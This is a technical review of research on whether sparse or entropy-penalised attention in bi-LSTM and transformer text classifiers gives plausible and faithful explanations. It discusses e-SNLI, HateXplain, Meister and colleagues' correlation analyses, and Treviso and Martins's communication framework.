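Few words lie above a high threshold, so S(t) is small there, and dividing by it makes mistakes near the top of the ranking count for more. Suppose the three highlighted words rank 2nd, 5th and 9th out of 12. Moving the 2nd-ranked word up to 1st raises AUROC from 0.63 to 0.67, and so does moving the 9th-ranked word up to 8th. The first move raises AUPRC from 0.41 to 0.58, but the second raises it only to 0.43.

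Nguyen and colleagues used AUROC in 2022 but switched to AUPRC in their later study, partly because annotators highlight only a few words. McDermott and colleagues showed that such an imbalance does not make AUPRC the better measure in general, although this is a common argument for it. The choice should depend on which mistakes matter. There is a reasonable case for AUPRC when attention weights are shown as shading, since readers will mostly notice the darkest words.

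### Moderate sparsity on e-SNLI

In *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025, first presented in 2021), Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot measured how plausible attention is without any penalty. They trained a bi-LSTM model with softmax attention on e-SNLI and looked at test pairs in which one sentence follows from the other. Annotators had highlighted about 18% of the words, and roughly three quarters of those were nouns, verbs or adjectives. The model's attention matched the highlights only loosely because it spread weight over many unimportant words.

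A simple rule did better. It scores each word by adding up the similarities between its vector and the vectors of the words in the other sentence, ignoring common function words. "Rug" in one sentence would score highly if the other contained "rug" or "carpet". Nguyen and colleagues treated this rule as the reference and tried many thresholds for it. At 85% of the thresholds, the human highlights matched the rule better than the model's attention did.

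In 2022 the same three researchers tested whether an entropy penalty would help. They trained the same architecture with eight values of λ and measured AUROC on pairs labelled as entailment or contradiction. The table gives their results, with the effective number of tokens calculated here from the average entropy. The last column gives AUROC after a mask removes the weight from all words except nouns, verbs and adjectives.

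| λ | Entropy | Effective tokens | Accuracy | AUROC | AUROC with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.927 | 6.9 | 0.786 | 0.643 | 0.710 |
| 0.001 | 1.857 | 6.4 | 0.789 | 0.672 | 0.717 |
| 0.005 | 1.065 | 2.9 | 0.785 | 0.721 | 0.725 |
| 0.006 | 0.931 | 2.5 | 0.786 | 0.727 | 0.722 |
| 0.007 | 0.278 | 1.3 | 0.774 | 0.698 | 0.693 |
| 0.008 | 0.063 | 1.1 | 0.764 | 0.648 | 0.584 |
| 0.009 | 0.067 | 1.1 | 0.763 | 0.688 | 0.607 |
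| 0.010 | 0.0004 | 1.0 | 0.759 | 0.557 | 0.551 |

Up to λ = 0.006, the penalty improved plausibility without reducing accuracy. AUROC rose from 0.643 to 0.727, and accuracy was 0.786 at both ends. The effective number of tokens fell from 6.9 to 2.5 over the same range.

The mask column indicates which words gained attention. Without a penalty, masking raised AUROC by 0.067. (The printed table gives 0.094, which does not match the two scores beside it.) At λ = 0.005 masking added almost nothing, so under the penalty attention had apparently already shifted towards nouns, verbs and adjectives. The task loss presumably caused this shift, because these words tend to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

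Raising λ further, from 0.006 to 0.007, cut entropy from 0.93 to 0.28. At 0.010, the average entropy was so close to zero that virtually every sentence must have had nearly all its attention on one word, and AUROC was only 0.557. Softmax still ranks the other words by their tiny weights, so unless the software rounded those weights to zero, the ceiling of 0.67 in the earlier example does not explain this low score, and the ranking itself had become little better than random.

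However, accuracy fell by only 2.7 percentage points, to 0.759, so a developer who watched accuracy alone could easily miss that the explanation had stopped working. Average entropy would be a much better warning sign.

Nguyen and colleagues trained only one model for each λ, so small differences in the table may be noise. The model at 0.009 scored 0.688 and the one at 0.008 scored 0.648, even though both had nearly collapsed. We would expect this difference if chance partly decides which word gets the most attention. Elsewhere in the paper, the unpenalised model has an AUROC of 0.648 and an accuracy of about 80%, compared with 0.643 and 78.6% in the table. If those figures come from a second training run on the same data, accuracy can vary by more than a percentage point between runs even without the sparsity penalty. The gain of 0.084 in AUROC looks too large and too steady to be chance,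 but the exact value of the best λ is uncertain.

### Masks and gradients as rivals

Nguyen and colleagues also reached an AUROC of about 0.72 without the penalty, using only the part-of-speech mask. They applied the mask in two ways. Applying it after training changes the displayed weights but not the model's predictions. During training, they instead added −∞ to the attention scores of the words it excludes before softmax, so that those words never receive any weight and the rest of the model adapts.

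| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Same weight of zero for every word | 0.500 |
| Ordinary attention | 0.648 |
| Similarity rule from 2021 | 0.686 |
| Mask after training | 0.717 |
| Mask during training | 0.726 |
| Entropy penalty, λ = 0.006 | 0.727 |

Masking during training barely affected accuracy, which was 79.6% compared with 80% for ordinary attention. The penalty gave about the same plausibility as a rule that any part-of-speech tagger can apply, but it needs no tagger and no decision about which kinds of word matter. That could be useful for tasks where the important words are negations or numbers, though Nguyen and colleagues (2022) did not test such a task.

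They also compared attention with saliency, a gradient-based estimate of feature importance. For each word, they took the largest absolute value in the gradient for its input vector. Saliency was more plausible than ordinary attention, but with masks the two were about equally plausible. The paper plots these results as curves and gives no numerical scores. Its abstract states that masks and regularisation beat saliency, but masks do so only when saliency is unmasked. They left open whether penalising attention also changes the saliency scores. If a penalty changed what the model relied on, we would expect those scores to change too.

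### Three datasets and three kinds of guidance

Nguyen and colleagues presented a larger study in June 2023 at NLDB, a conference on natural language and information systems, but only put the text online in January 2025. The study covers hate speech (HateXplain) and restaurant reviews (Yelp-HAT) as well as e-SNLI, with λ between 0 and 0.1 and three runs for each setting.

They compared the entropy penalty with two methods that train the model to attend to specified words. All three add a term, multiplied by λ, to the classification loss.

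Supervision trains the attention scores on the human highlights themselves. Applying this directly to the weights did not work in their experiments. One difficulty is that the weights sum to 1, so five highlighted words cannot each have a weight of 1. They therefore passed each score z_i through a sigmoid, b_i = 1/(1 + exp(−z_i)), which gives every word its own number between 0 and 1. With y_i = 1 for a highlighted word and 0 for any other, they measured the overlap as

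J = Σ b_i y_i / (Σ b_i + Σ y_i − Σ b_i y_i)

This is the Jaccard index, the size of the intersection divided by the size of the union. Training aims to push it towards 1, although the printed loss omits the minus sign needed for minimisation. They chose this loss because one that treated every word separately would mostly reward low scores on the many unhighlighted words. The classifier still received a softmax-weighted average.

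The other method, which they call semi-supervision, replaces the highlights with a heuristic that gives weight only to nouns, verbs and adjectives. For e-SNLI, it weights these words by their similarity to the words of the other sentence. For the two classification datasets, it weights them by how often annotators highlighted them in the reference data, so it still depends on human annotation. Training then penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the attention weights and the heuristic weights.

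In their main results, Nguyen and colleagues report that supervision and the entropy penalty both improved AUPRC on all three datasets with one bi-LSTM layer. Later in the paper, they report no improvement from the penalty on Yelp-HAT, which they describe as an easy task, so the evidence for the penalty on that dataset is unclear. In their conclusion, they describe the penalty's overall effect on plausibility as marginal, a weaker verdict than the one they reached in 2022 on e-SNLI alone.

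The heuristic improved plausibility on e-SNLI and Yelp-HAT but had little effect on HateXplain. A list of often-highlighted words works reasonably well for restaurant reviews, where "delicious" nearly always signals praise. In posts about social groups, the same word can be hateful in one context and harmless in another. The heuristic also limits what a model can learn from it. As training pushed attention towards the heuristic, AUPRC settled near the heuristic's own score, 0.65 on Yelp-HAT and 0.52 on HateXplain.

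The methods also differed in their effect on classification. The heuristic was the most stable as λ increased, whereas the entropy penalty soon reduced the F-score. Supervision lowered performance somewhat on e-SNLI, which the paper attributes to annotators being told not to highlight words that both sentences share. A model may need those words to check that both sentences describe the same thing. Making attention more plausible by this measure can therefore direct the model away from useful evidence.

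### Attention on "with" and "rug"

One e-SNLI pair from the larger study illustrates collapse. The first sentence describes two children lying on a rug with some wooden bricks between them, and the second is "Two children are on a rug". Without a penalty, attention covers several words in each. As λ increases, words drop out one by one. At λ = 0.06, only "with" remains in the first sentence and only "rug" in the second.

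A reader could make some sense of the weight on "rug", since the word appears in both sentences, but the weight on "with" does not help explain the prediction. The F-score on the dataset had fallen from 0.815 to about 0.793, so most predictions were still correct. A model can predict correctly while attending to "with" because contextualisation allows the vector at that word to carry information about the children and the rug.

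This single example does not show how many other pairs had collapsed at that setting. The average entropies from 2022 are better evidence that collapse can affect nearly a whole dataset.

The later study penalises normalised entropy, so its λ of 0.06 is not six times as strong a penalty as the 0.010 that caused full collapse in 2022. Counting full stops, the first sentence has 19 tokens and the second has 7, so 0.06 is equivalent to about 0.020 and 0.031 respectively on the 2022 scale. Both are well above 0.010, so collapse is unsurprising. With normalisation, the same λ also penalises entropy more strongly in short texts than in long ones.

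### A confusing account of recall

Nguyen and colleagues also measured recall and specificity to see whether the penalty was removing the right words. They rescaled the weights in each text so that the smallest became 0 and the largest 1, and counted every word above 0.5 as selected. They write that the penalty increased recall and reduced specificity, and they interpret the drop in specificity as a rise in false negatives, meaning highlighted words that attention missed.

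This does not fit the standard definitions. *LIUBoost* (2017), a paper on classifying unbalanced data, defines recall as TP/(TP + FN) and the false positive rate as FP/(FP + TN), where TP, FP, TN and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. Specificity is 1 minus the false positive rate. More false negatives would therefore lower recall but not change specificity. Lower specificity would mean that attention had selected more unhighlighted words.

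The reported directions of change in recall and specificity are also odd for a method that removes words. In the 12-word example, attention on a single highlighted word has a recall of only 0.33 and a specificity of 1. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the penalty makes the model more conservative, while supervision does the opposite by selecting more correct words along with more wrong ones. This conclusion would fit the reported results if somebody had swapped the names of the two measures, but this is only a guess. Until someone checks the underlying figures, the AUPRC results and the examples are safer to rely on than this part of the analysis.

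### Deeper encoders and lower plausibility

The number of encoder layers mattered more than the training method. Nguyen and colleagues trained models with one, three and five stacked bi-LSTM layers. As they added layers, classification improved and AUPRC fell, whether they trained with the entropy penalty, the heuristic or the human highlights.

They suggest that stacked layers keep the information needed for classification but suppress whatever distinguishes one token from another. If the vectors at "children", "with" and "rug" all summarise the sentence, the attention layer has little basis for weighting one above the others. They had hoped that a sparsity penalty or the heuristic would counteract the nearly uniform attention that earlier research had linked to deeper encoders. A penalty can make such attention sparse, but when the vectors are this similar, attending to an arbitrary word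 will hardly increase the task loss.

Developers who select a model by its accuracy will therefore tend to pick a deeper one with less plausible attention. This trend also limits how far the encouraging results from 2022 apply, since they came from a single bi-LSTM layer. Nguyen and colleagues took it as a reason to doubt attention-based explanations in deep transformers, where their preliminary experiments had found no single layer or head that looked promising.

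### Agreement with people and the model's actual evidence

DeYoung and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that agreement with human highlights does not show that a model relied on the highlighted words. In these experiments, agreement could even be a sign that an explanation is unfaithful. The sentence pairs behind e-SNLI contain accidental patterns, such as words about animals and the outdoors that appear far more often in entailment pairs, and a simple model can often guess the label from just one sentence of the pair. Nguyen and colleagues observed that if a model exploits such patterns, attention weights that reflect its reasoning should look implausible to anyone unaware of the patterns. An explanation with an AUROC of 0.727 might therefore be less faithful than one with an AUROC of 0.643.

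Comparing the displayed weights with human highlights can't rule out that the classifier draws its evidence from somewhere else in the encoder, because neither would change if it did. Later work on transformers gives good reason to take that possibility seriously. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) trained top-layer attention to match human highlights and raised its AUROC from 0.356 to 0.786, but most other measures of token importance hardly changed. Herrewijnen and colleagues (2026) likewise found that changes in BERT's attention did not carry over to explanations from SHAP, which estimates each token's contribution to the prediction.

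## Tests of whether sparse weights reflect what drives the prediction

Researchers have to experiment on a model to find out whether it relied on the words it attended to. Meister and colleagues did this for sparse attention in 2021 by measuring how strongly each word affected the output of several text classifiers. In 2022, Pandey and colleagues built artificial tasks in which they knew which part of the input determined the answer.

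On text, sparse attention was a good guide to which encoder vectors the classifier used, but a much weaker guide to which words mattered. The results therefore give little support to sparse attention as an explanation. They do not prove that sparsity makes explanations worse, because some of this gap comes from how zero weights affect the correlation.

### Measuring the effect of a word

Meister and colleagues used three English datasets with two labels each. IMDb and SST contain film reviews labelled positive or negative, and 20News contains newsgroup posts labelled by topic. The training sets range from 1,426 texts for 20News to 25,000 for IMDb. The team trained a bi-LSTM with additive attention and a small transformer (two layers, one attention head) with dot-product attention. To make attention sparse, they replaced softmax with sparsemax or with sparsegen, whose λ setting controls the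 sparsity. They did not try an entropy penalty, so their results apply to sparsity regularisation only indirectly.

They measured feature importance with gradients and leave-one-out, as Jain and Wallace had done, and expressed each as a share of the total over all words. With ŷ for the output and x_i for the vector that the lookup table assigns to word i, gradient importance is

g(x_i) = ‖∂ŷ/∂x_i‖ / Σ_k ‖∂ŷ/∂x_k‖

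With ŷ₋ᵢ for the output without word i, leave-one-out importance is

D(x_i) = |ŷ − ŷ₋ᵢ| / Σ_k |ŷ − ŷ₋ₖ|

Suppose a model gives the earlier film review a 0.80 probability of being positive. Deleting "wonderful" lowers this to 0.40, deleting "drags" raises it to 0.90, and deleting any other word changes nothing. The changes of 0.40 and 0.10 total 0.50, so "wonderful" has an importance of 0.80 and "drags" has 0.20.

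Both measures also work on the hidden vectors h_i that the encoder produces, so Meister and colleagues could check separately whether attention matched the importance of the hidden vectors and whether it matched that of the words.

### Each hidden vector draws on many words

A weight on a hidden vector amounts to a weight on a word only if the vector depends mainly on that word. To test whether it does, Meister and colleagues again used gradients, this time to measure how strongly each word influenced the length of each hidden vector. They calculated the normalised entropy of these influences, which is 0 if a single word determines the vector and 1 if all words in the text influence it equally.

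| Model | IMDb | 20News | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-LSTM, softmax | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Bi-LSTM, sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Transformer, softmax | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Transformer, sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

In a ten-word text, an entropy of 0.46 is equivalent to about 3 equally influential words, and an entropy of 0.93 to 8 or 9. In a 179-token review, the average length in Jain and Wallace's film data, an entropy of 0.71 is equivalent to about 40. The relationship between words and hidden vectors is therefore far from one-to-one.

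A vector's own word can have the largest influence even when entropy is high. Suppose that in a 179-token review the own word has 30% of the influence and the other 178 words share the rest equally. The normalised entropy is then 0.82, even though the own word has about 76 times as much influence as any other. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, found something similar in BERT, a transformer encoder. After the first layer, a token's median contribution to its own vector was 30.6%, and it fell further with depth, but the token usually remained the largest contributor. They could also recover the original token from most hidden vectors, though less reliably in later layers. Attention on a vector therefore carries some information about the word at that position, but most of what the classifier receives from the vector may come from other words.

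Meister and colleagues suggest that sparse attention may encourage more contextualisation. If the classifier uses only a few vectors, training may push the encoder to gather information into them. But their entropy results do not support this. Entropy is lower with sparsemax than with softmax in five of the six comparisons, although the differences are mostly smaller than the standard deviations.

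They have better evidence that training can move information between vectors. They looked for attention weights as different as possible from those of a trained model. When they kept the original model's parameters, accuracy fell by 3 to 18 percentage points. When they trained a new model to produce such weights, accuracy stayed within about 2 points of the original, even though the weights were just as different. The new encoders had presumably learned to put the useful information in the vectors that received the most weight. An encoder trained with sparse attention could do the same.

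### Why attention can land on "with"

Later research on language models suggests that words with little meaning of their own may be good places to store context. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, took a single token's vectors from all layers of a language model and trained a second copy of the model to reconstruct the preceding text from them. Punctuation and determiners such as "the" gave the best reconstructions, while nouns gave some of the worst. This held for OPT, Phi and Llama models of several sizes.

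Removing such tokens also hurt performance. When Razzhigaev and colleagues deleted common function words from the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the accuracy of Llama 3 8B fell from 43.0% to 36.5%. Accuracy still fell to 40.3% when they deleted only words and punctuation that GPT-4o had marked as safe to remove. Text with missing words is unusual for a language model, so the drop may partly reflect bad grammar rather than lost context.

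Dangal and Shakya tested whether replacing function words near a word that the model had to predict did more damage than replacing the same number of content words. The result depended on the model. For prepositions, it did more damage in OPT-1.3B at 16 of the 21 distances they tried, but never in a Llama model with 1.24 billion parameters. They concluded that function words contribute through what their hidden vectors compute, not through the amount of attention they receive.

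None of these experiments used a bi-LSTM or an entropy penalty, but they make the collapse of attention onto "with" in Nguyen and colleagues' example easier to understand. A reader who sees "with" shaded cannot tell which words its vector summarises.

### Hidden vectors compared with words

Meister and colleagues next compared attention with both kinds of importance, using the same Kendall rank correlation as Jain and Wallace. The table gives the results for gradient importance, with softmax before the arrow and sparsemax after it.

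| Model and dataset | Attention and hidden vectors | Attention and words |
|---|---|---|
| Bi-LSTM, IMDb | 0.77 → 0.98 | 0.36 → 0.31 |
| Bi-LSTM, 20News | 0.78 → 0.98 | 0.24 → 0.25 |
| Bi-LSTM, SST | 0.80 → 0.97 | 0.25 → 0.45 |
| Transformer, IMDb | 0.76 → 0.92 | 0.67 → 0.44 |
| Transformer, 20News | 0.62 → 0.76 | 0.54 → 0.47 |
| Transformer, SST | 0.89 → 0.88 | 0.72 → 0.67 |

Sparsemax made the bi-LSTM's attention correlate almost perfectly with the importance of its hidden vectors. The correlation with word importance fell in four of the six cases and rose in two, including a large rise for the bi-LSTM on SST.

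The leave-one-out results for words were even more mixed. The correlation fell in three cases and rose in three, mostly by small amounts. The average across all six cases hardly changed, at 0.24 with softmax and 0.25 with sparsemax. Overall, sparsemax did not consistently make attention a better or worse guide to the important words.

Meister and colleagues drew a more negative conclusion, mainly from sparsegen. On IMDb, the correlation between attention and word importance tended to fall as they raised λ to make attention sparser. They called this surprising and wrote that sparsity might lead to less faithful explanations. They plotted the trend only for IMDb. On the other two datasets, across both importance measures, the sparsemax correlations with word importance rose in four cases and fell in four.

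### How zeros affect the correlation

The correlation of 0.98 with hidden vectors is partly built into the method, because a token with zero attention weight automatically has zero importance if its hidden vector does not feed into the query. The classifier receives the average c = Σ α_i h_i, so a small change in h_i affects c in proportion to α_i. The change can also alter the attention score z_i, but sparsemax normally keeps a zero weight at zero after a small change in score. The gradient for a hidden vector with zero weight is therefore exactly zero. Its leave-one-out importance is also zero, because removing it leaves the average unchanged.

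This matters because of how the Kendall correlation handles ties. Meister and colleagues used a version called τ-b:

τ_b = (C − D) / √(P_α P_I)

C is the number of token pairs that attention and importance put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. P_α is the number of pairs whose attention weights differ, and P_I is the number whose importance differs.

Suppose sparsemax gives nonzero weight to only 3 of a text's 100 tokens. Then 291 pairs contain one token with weight and one without, and both lists order all of these pairs the same way. The lists can disagree only on the 3 pairs among the weighted tokens. Even if they disagree on all 3, τ-b is (291 − 3)/294 = 0.98.

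For words, the zeros have the opposite effect. A word with zero attention can still influence the output through other hidden vectors, so its importance is rarely zero. Attention then has 4,656 tied pairs whose words can differ in importance, and these ties lower τ-b. Even if attention selected exactly the three most important words and ordered them correctly, τ-b would be only 294/√(294 × 4,950) = 0.24.

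The same calculation for other degrees of sparsity shows how strong the effect is. It assumes no ties in importance among the words or among the hidden vectors with nonzero weight.

| Tokens with weight, out of 100 | Lowest possible τ-b with hidden vectors | Highest possible τ-b with words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 30 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| 100 | −1.00 | 1.00 |

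A perfectly faithful selection of three words could therefore produce a correlation near 1 for hidden vectors and a low correlation for words, the pattern that seems to count against sparse attention. Ties may also partly explain the downward trend on IMDb, because the highest possible correlation with words falls as more weights reach zero.

We can't tell how much of the drop from 0.67 to 0.44 on IMDb comes from ties between words with zero weight, because Meister and colleagues did not report how many words kept some weight. Ties alone could account for the whole drop if about one word in ten did, but if half did, sparse attention really had become a worse guide. A fairer test would count how many of the k words that keep some weight are also among the k most important words. The rise from 0.25 to 0.45 for the bi-LSTM on SST is harder to dismiss, because ties would have lowered it.

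### A result with the wrong sign

Sparse attention might still help indirectly if it made the model rely on fewer words. Meister and colleagues tested this by calculating the entropy of word importance for models with different values of λ in sparsegen. Low entropy would mean that a few words drive the prediction, whether or not they receive high attention weights.

| Correlation of λ with the entropy of word importance | IMDb | 20News | SST |
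|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-LSTM | −0.935 | −0.675 | −0.866 |
| Transformer | −0.830 | −0.409 | −0.810 |

A larger λ makes attention sparser, so these negative correlations mean that entropy fell as sparsity increased. The models would then have relied on somewhat fewer words, as supporters of sparse attention hoped. But the paper describes the same numbers as showing that entropy increases with sparsity. The version published at ACL in August 2021 has the same numbers and interpretation.

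Either the table has the wrong sign or the sentence is mistaken. Until someone reruns the experiment, this result shouldn't count as evidence for or against sparse attention. The paper also reports that the entropy of word importance was quite high in every setting, a finding the mismatch does not affect. A Kendall correlation depends only on rank order, so even a value of −0.935 is compatible with a very small fall in entropy. Sparse attention could therefore have slightly concentrated the models' reliance on words without limiting it to a few.

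### Importance measures are not ground truth

These correlations all compare attention with gradients or leave-one-out, neither of which perfectly captures what the model did. Meister and colleagues acknowledged this, repeating Wiegreffe and Pinter's point that a weak correlation does not rule out attention as an explanation.

In Meister and colleagues' IMDb transformer with sparsemax, attention had a correlation of 0.92 with the gradient importance of the hidden vectors but only 0.19 with their leave-one-out importance, although the weights and vectors were the same. One possible reason is that deleting a vector changes the average only to the extent that the vector differs from the others. If contextualisation has made the vectors similar, deleting one with a large weight may have little effect. This could explain the low correlation only if many vectors kept some weight, because many zero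 weights would have raised it. Meister and colleagues do not explain the difference. They also write that, under leave-one-out, attention correlated better with the importance of hidden vectors than with that of words in all models, but their detailed results for the transformer mostly show the reverse.

Leave-one-out is also weak because it tests the model on texts with a word missing after training it on complete texts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful if it predicts what happens when someone changes the input and if training has prepared the model for changes of that kind. By this definition, leave-one-out is not a valid test of an ordinary classifier, because the broken sentence itself could cause a large change in output.

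Meister and colleagues called their analysis preliminary and recommended repeating it with the ERASER benchmark. In an early version of the paper, they also mentioned previous work in which sparse attention had been useful by another measure. They concluded that, without a concrete reason, nobody should assume sparse attention improves interpretability. This conclusion remains fair despite the problems with the correlations, because they looked for evidence of such an improvement in several ways and found very little.

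### Tasks with a known answer

Pandey and colleagues used tasks with a known correct explanation instead of importance measures. Each input has nine segments. One segment, the foreground, determines the label, and the other eight come from a background distribution that is the same for every label, so an explanation is correct if it points to the foreground. The model has one network that gives each segment an attention score and another that classifies the weighted average of the segments.

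Pandey and colleagues first used softmax on simple two-dimensional points to show that a model can be completely accurate and still attend to the wrong place. In one example with three classes, the scoring network ranked the foreground above the background for two classes but often below it for the third. The model attended correctly in only about 67% of cases, yet it labelled every input correctly. This is possible because the foreground still affects the average at a low weight. The averages for the third class fell in a region of their own, which the classifier learned to recognise. Such a model, they write, might highlight a patch of blue sky as the reason for labelling an image "dog".

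When a model was accurate but attended to the wrong segment, its attention was usually spread out, so the researchers expected sparsity to help. They tested this on the image mosaics described earlier. The table includes two additional methods and covers the version in which the model averages the images themselves.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Foreground has the highest score (%) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
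| Softmax | 95.0 | 79.8 | 1.03 |
| Entropy penalty | 94.8 | 80.0 | 0.81 |
| Sparsemax | 95.8 | 91.4 | 0.49 |
| Spherical softmax | 95.2 | 91.1 | 1.06 |
| Hard attention | 92.1 | 87.6 | 0.07 |

Models with sparsemax chose the right image much more often than those with ordinary softmax, which is this experiment's best evidence for sparse attention. But models with spherical softmax did almost as well, with an entropy as high as that of ordinary softmax. Spherical softmax squares each score and divides by the sum of the squares, so it rarely gives an exact zero. When the models averaged hidden-layer vectors, sparsemax had no advantage over ordinary softmax, and spherical softmax did best, at 91.3%, despite having the highest entropy. The choice of normaliser clearly affected what the models learned, but the concentration of the weights doesn't seem to be the reason.

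The experiments may not have tested the entropy penalty fairly. Pandey and colleagues tried only three strengths, from 0.001 to 0.005, and the penalty reduced entropy much less than sparsemax did. They also averaged the results over only two or three training runs. A stronger penalty might have improved the choice of image, although the theory gives little reason to expect it.

### A suspicious result for hard attention

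Hard attention selects a single segment and passes only that one to the classifier, but this doesn't seem to guarantee a faithful explanation. On the two-dimensional points, Pandey and colleagues reported that hard attention was 97.3% accurate but gave the foreground the highest score in only 12.1% of cases, close to the 11.1% expected from choosing one of the nine segments at random.

These two figures can't both be right if the model worked as the paper describes. At test time the classifier receives only the segment with the highest score, which would be a background segment in about 88% of cases. Background segments come from the same distribution for all three labels, so the classifier can do no better than chance on them. Because the labels are equally common, these cases can add at most 33 percentage points to overall accuracy. Even if the classifier were right whenever it received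 the foreground, accuracy could not exceed about 45%. Either one of the figures is wrong or the evaluation differed from the description, so the result is not good evidence that an accurate model with hard attention can select the wrong input. The softmax examples don't have this problem, because the average always includes some of the foreground.

These tasks also leave out the main difficulty with text, which is that an encoder mixes information from other words into each word's vector. Here the network processes each segment separately, even when the model averages hidden-layer vectors, so each segment's vector contains information about that segment only. The good results for sparsemax on mosaics therefore don't conflict with the findings of Meister and colleagues. Sparse attention may help a model find a single relevant segment but still fail to identify the relevant words in text after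 an encoder has mixed their information.

### Later tests outside text

Nobody appears to have repeated Meister and colleagues' experiments on text in 2025 or 2026. The survey by Saha and colleagues, which covers papers up to 2025, still cites the Meister study for the effect of sparse attention on interpretability. The most relevant newer tests use images or simulated objects.

Some tests train models to predict how objects in a scene will move. The researchers know which objects influence each other, so they can compare the model's connections with the true ones. In *Learning Local Causal World Models with State Space Models and Attention* (2025), the main model without sparsity regularisation had an average of 16.4 connections that differed from the true set, because it connected every pair of objects. Regularisation reduced this average to 1.4. For a transformer, it reduced the number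 from 16.8 to 11.2. Prediction error changed much less in both models.

Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024) explain in *SPARTAN* why ordinary attention weights may fail at this task. A model can predict well as long as the object that matters has some weight, and training does not require that weight to be the largest. Ignoring all weights below a threshold can therefore keep false connections and remove true ones. They instead penalise the number of open connections, counting indirect paths through several layers as well as direct ones. Their model identified the true connections more accurately than earlier methods.

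Counting indirect paths accounts for one form of contextualisation, because it includes information that reaches an object through an intermediate token. Physical scenes suit sparse attention unusually well because each token represents one object, and most objects do not affect each other at a given moment. The meaning of a sentence, however, often depends on many words at once, so a similar penalty might remove connections that a text model needs.

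*Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (2026) found a more modest relationship in image classifiers. The concentration of individual attention heads had a correlation of 0.39 with a faithfulness score based on inserting and deleting parts of the image. Explanations built from the most concentrated heads also scored better than those built from all heads, so concentration may be useful for choosing which heads to show people. But the study compared heads within the same kind of model, so it does not show whether training a head to be more concentrated would make its explanations more faithful.

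## Experiments that show a reader or classifier only the selected words

Researchers can also test an explanation by showing only the selected words to a person or a second model and checking whether they can still work out the original output. For example, most people would guess the film review's label correctly if they saw only "simply wonderful".

*The Explanation Game* (Treviso and Martins, 2020) used this design to compare sparse attention with other ways of explaining a classifier. Words with high attention weights were informative, but when the number of selected words was fixed, sparse attention was rarely much better than softmax attention. Other researchers have built the restriction into the model, so that the network making the prediction never receives the unselected words. The explanation may still not be meaningful, because the choice of words can encode the label.

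### Classifier, explainer and layperson

Treviso and Martins's framework has three roles. A classifier labels a text. An explainer, which has access to the text and the label, sends a message made of words from the text, without their order. A layperson, who may be a person or a simple model, then uses the message to guess the classifier's label. The communication success rate (CSR) is the share of texts for which the guess is right:

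CSR = (texts where the layperson's label matches the classifier's) / (all texts)

The layperson succeeds by matching the classifier's prediction, even when that prediction is wrong. If the classifier mistakes a negative review for a positive one, the layperson has to answer "positive".

In the main experiments, the layperson was a linear model, which learns a score for how strongly each word indicates each label and adds up the scores. Treviso and Martins trained a new one on each explainer's messages. They kept it simple because a more powerful model might succeed even with bad explanations.

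The experiments used five datasets. SST and IMDb contain film reviews, which average 19 tokens in SST and 280 in IMDb. AgNews contains news articles about world affairs or business, and Yelp contains reviews in five classes. SNLI contains the sentence pairs on which e-SNLI is based. Its message words came only from the first sentence of each pair, and the layperson also received the whole second sentence.

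The classifiers were bi-LSTM models with additive attention, trained separately with softmax, 1.5-entmax and sparsemax. Their accuracies were within one percentage point of each other on every dataset. Treviso and Martins compared these ways of choosing k words:

- attention: the k words with the highest weights
- gradients: the k words with the largest product of input vector and gradient, in absolute value
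- erasure: the word with the highest attention weight, then the highest after blanking out that word and running the classifier again, and so on
- random choice

Erasure is therefore a variant of attention here rather than an independent method. On IMDb, its messages overlapped with those from softmax attention by 0.85 on average, where 1 means identical messages.

### Matching the length of the messages

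A longer message can carry more information, so a fair comparison needs messages of equal length. Treviso and Martins set k to 5 for SST, 4 for SNLI and 10 for the other three datasets.

They also tested messages containing every word with nonzero weight, which is the natural way to use sparse attention. The length of these messages varied greatly, averaging 24 words on Yelp with sparsemax and 61 with 1.5-entmax, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of ten-word messages.

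Even with a fixed k, message lengths may not have matched exactly. Sparsemax gave nonzero weight to an average of only 2.6 words on SST and 4.1 on AgNews, and its scores on both datasets were identical with and without the limit of five words. Its messages were probably shorter than five words, which would make its results there slightly more impressive.

On IMDb and SNLI, the communication success rate (CSR) rose at first as the number of words sent, k, increased, and then fell. Treviso and Martins explain that if the explainer sends the whole document, the message contains no information about how the classifier behaves, and the layperson becomes another classifier.

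### Results with a trained layperson

The table shows the CSR in percent for messages with a fixed k.

| Choice of words | SST | IMDb | AgNews | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 69.4 | 67.3 | 92.4 | 58.3 | 75.8 |
| Gradients | 79.4 | 86.3 | 96.5 | 70.5 | 76.7 |
| Erasure | 80.1 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 78.7 | 77.9 |
| Softmax attention | 84.2 | 93.1 | 97.6 | 81.0 | 78.7 |
| 1.5-entmax attention | 85.2 | 93.3 | 97.3 | 82.2 | 80.2 |
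| Sparsemax attention | 85.2 | 93.3 | 95.9 | 82.5 | 82.9 |

Softmax attention beat gradients on all five datasets, and by more than ten points on Yelp. Methods have less room to differ on AgNews and SNLI, because ten random words are usually enough to tell world news from business news, and the layperson was right about 74% of the time on SNLI when given only the second sentence.

Sparsemax had a higher CSR than softmax on four datasets, but the difference was larger than two points only on SNLI. Sending every word with nonzero weight changed the sparsemax results by about one point at most. With 1.5-entmax, sending all these words lowered the CSR on SNLI by three points, although the messages were about three times as long.

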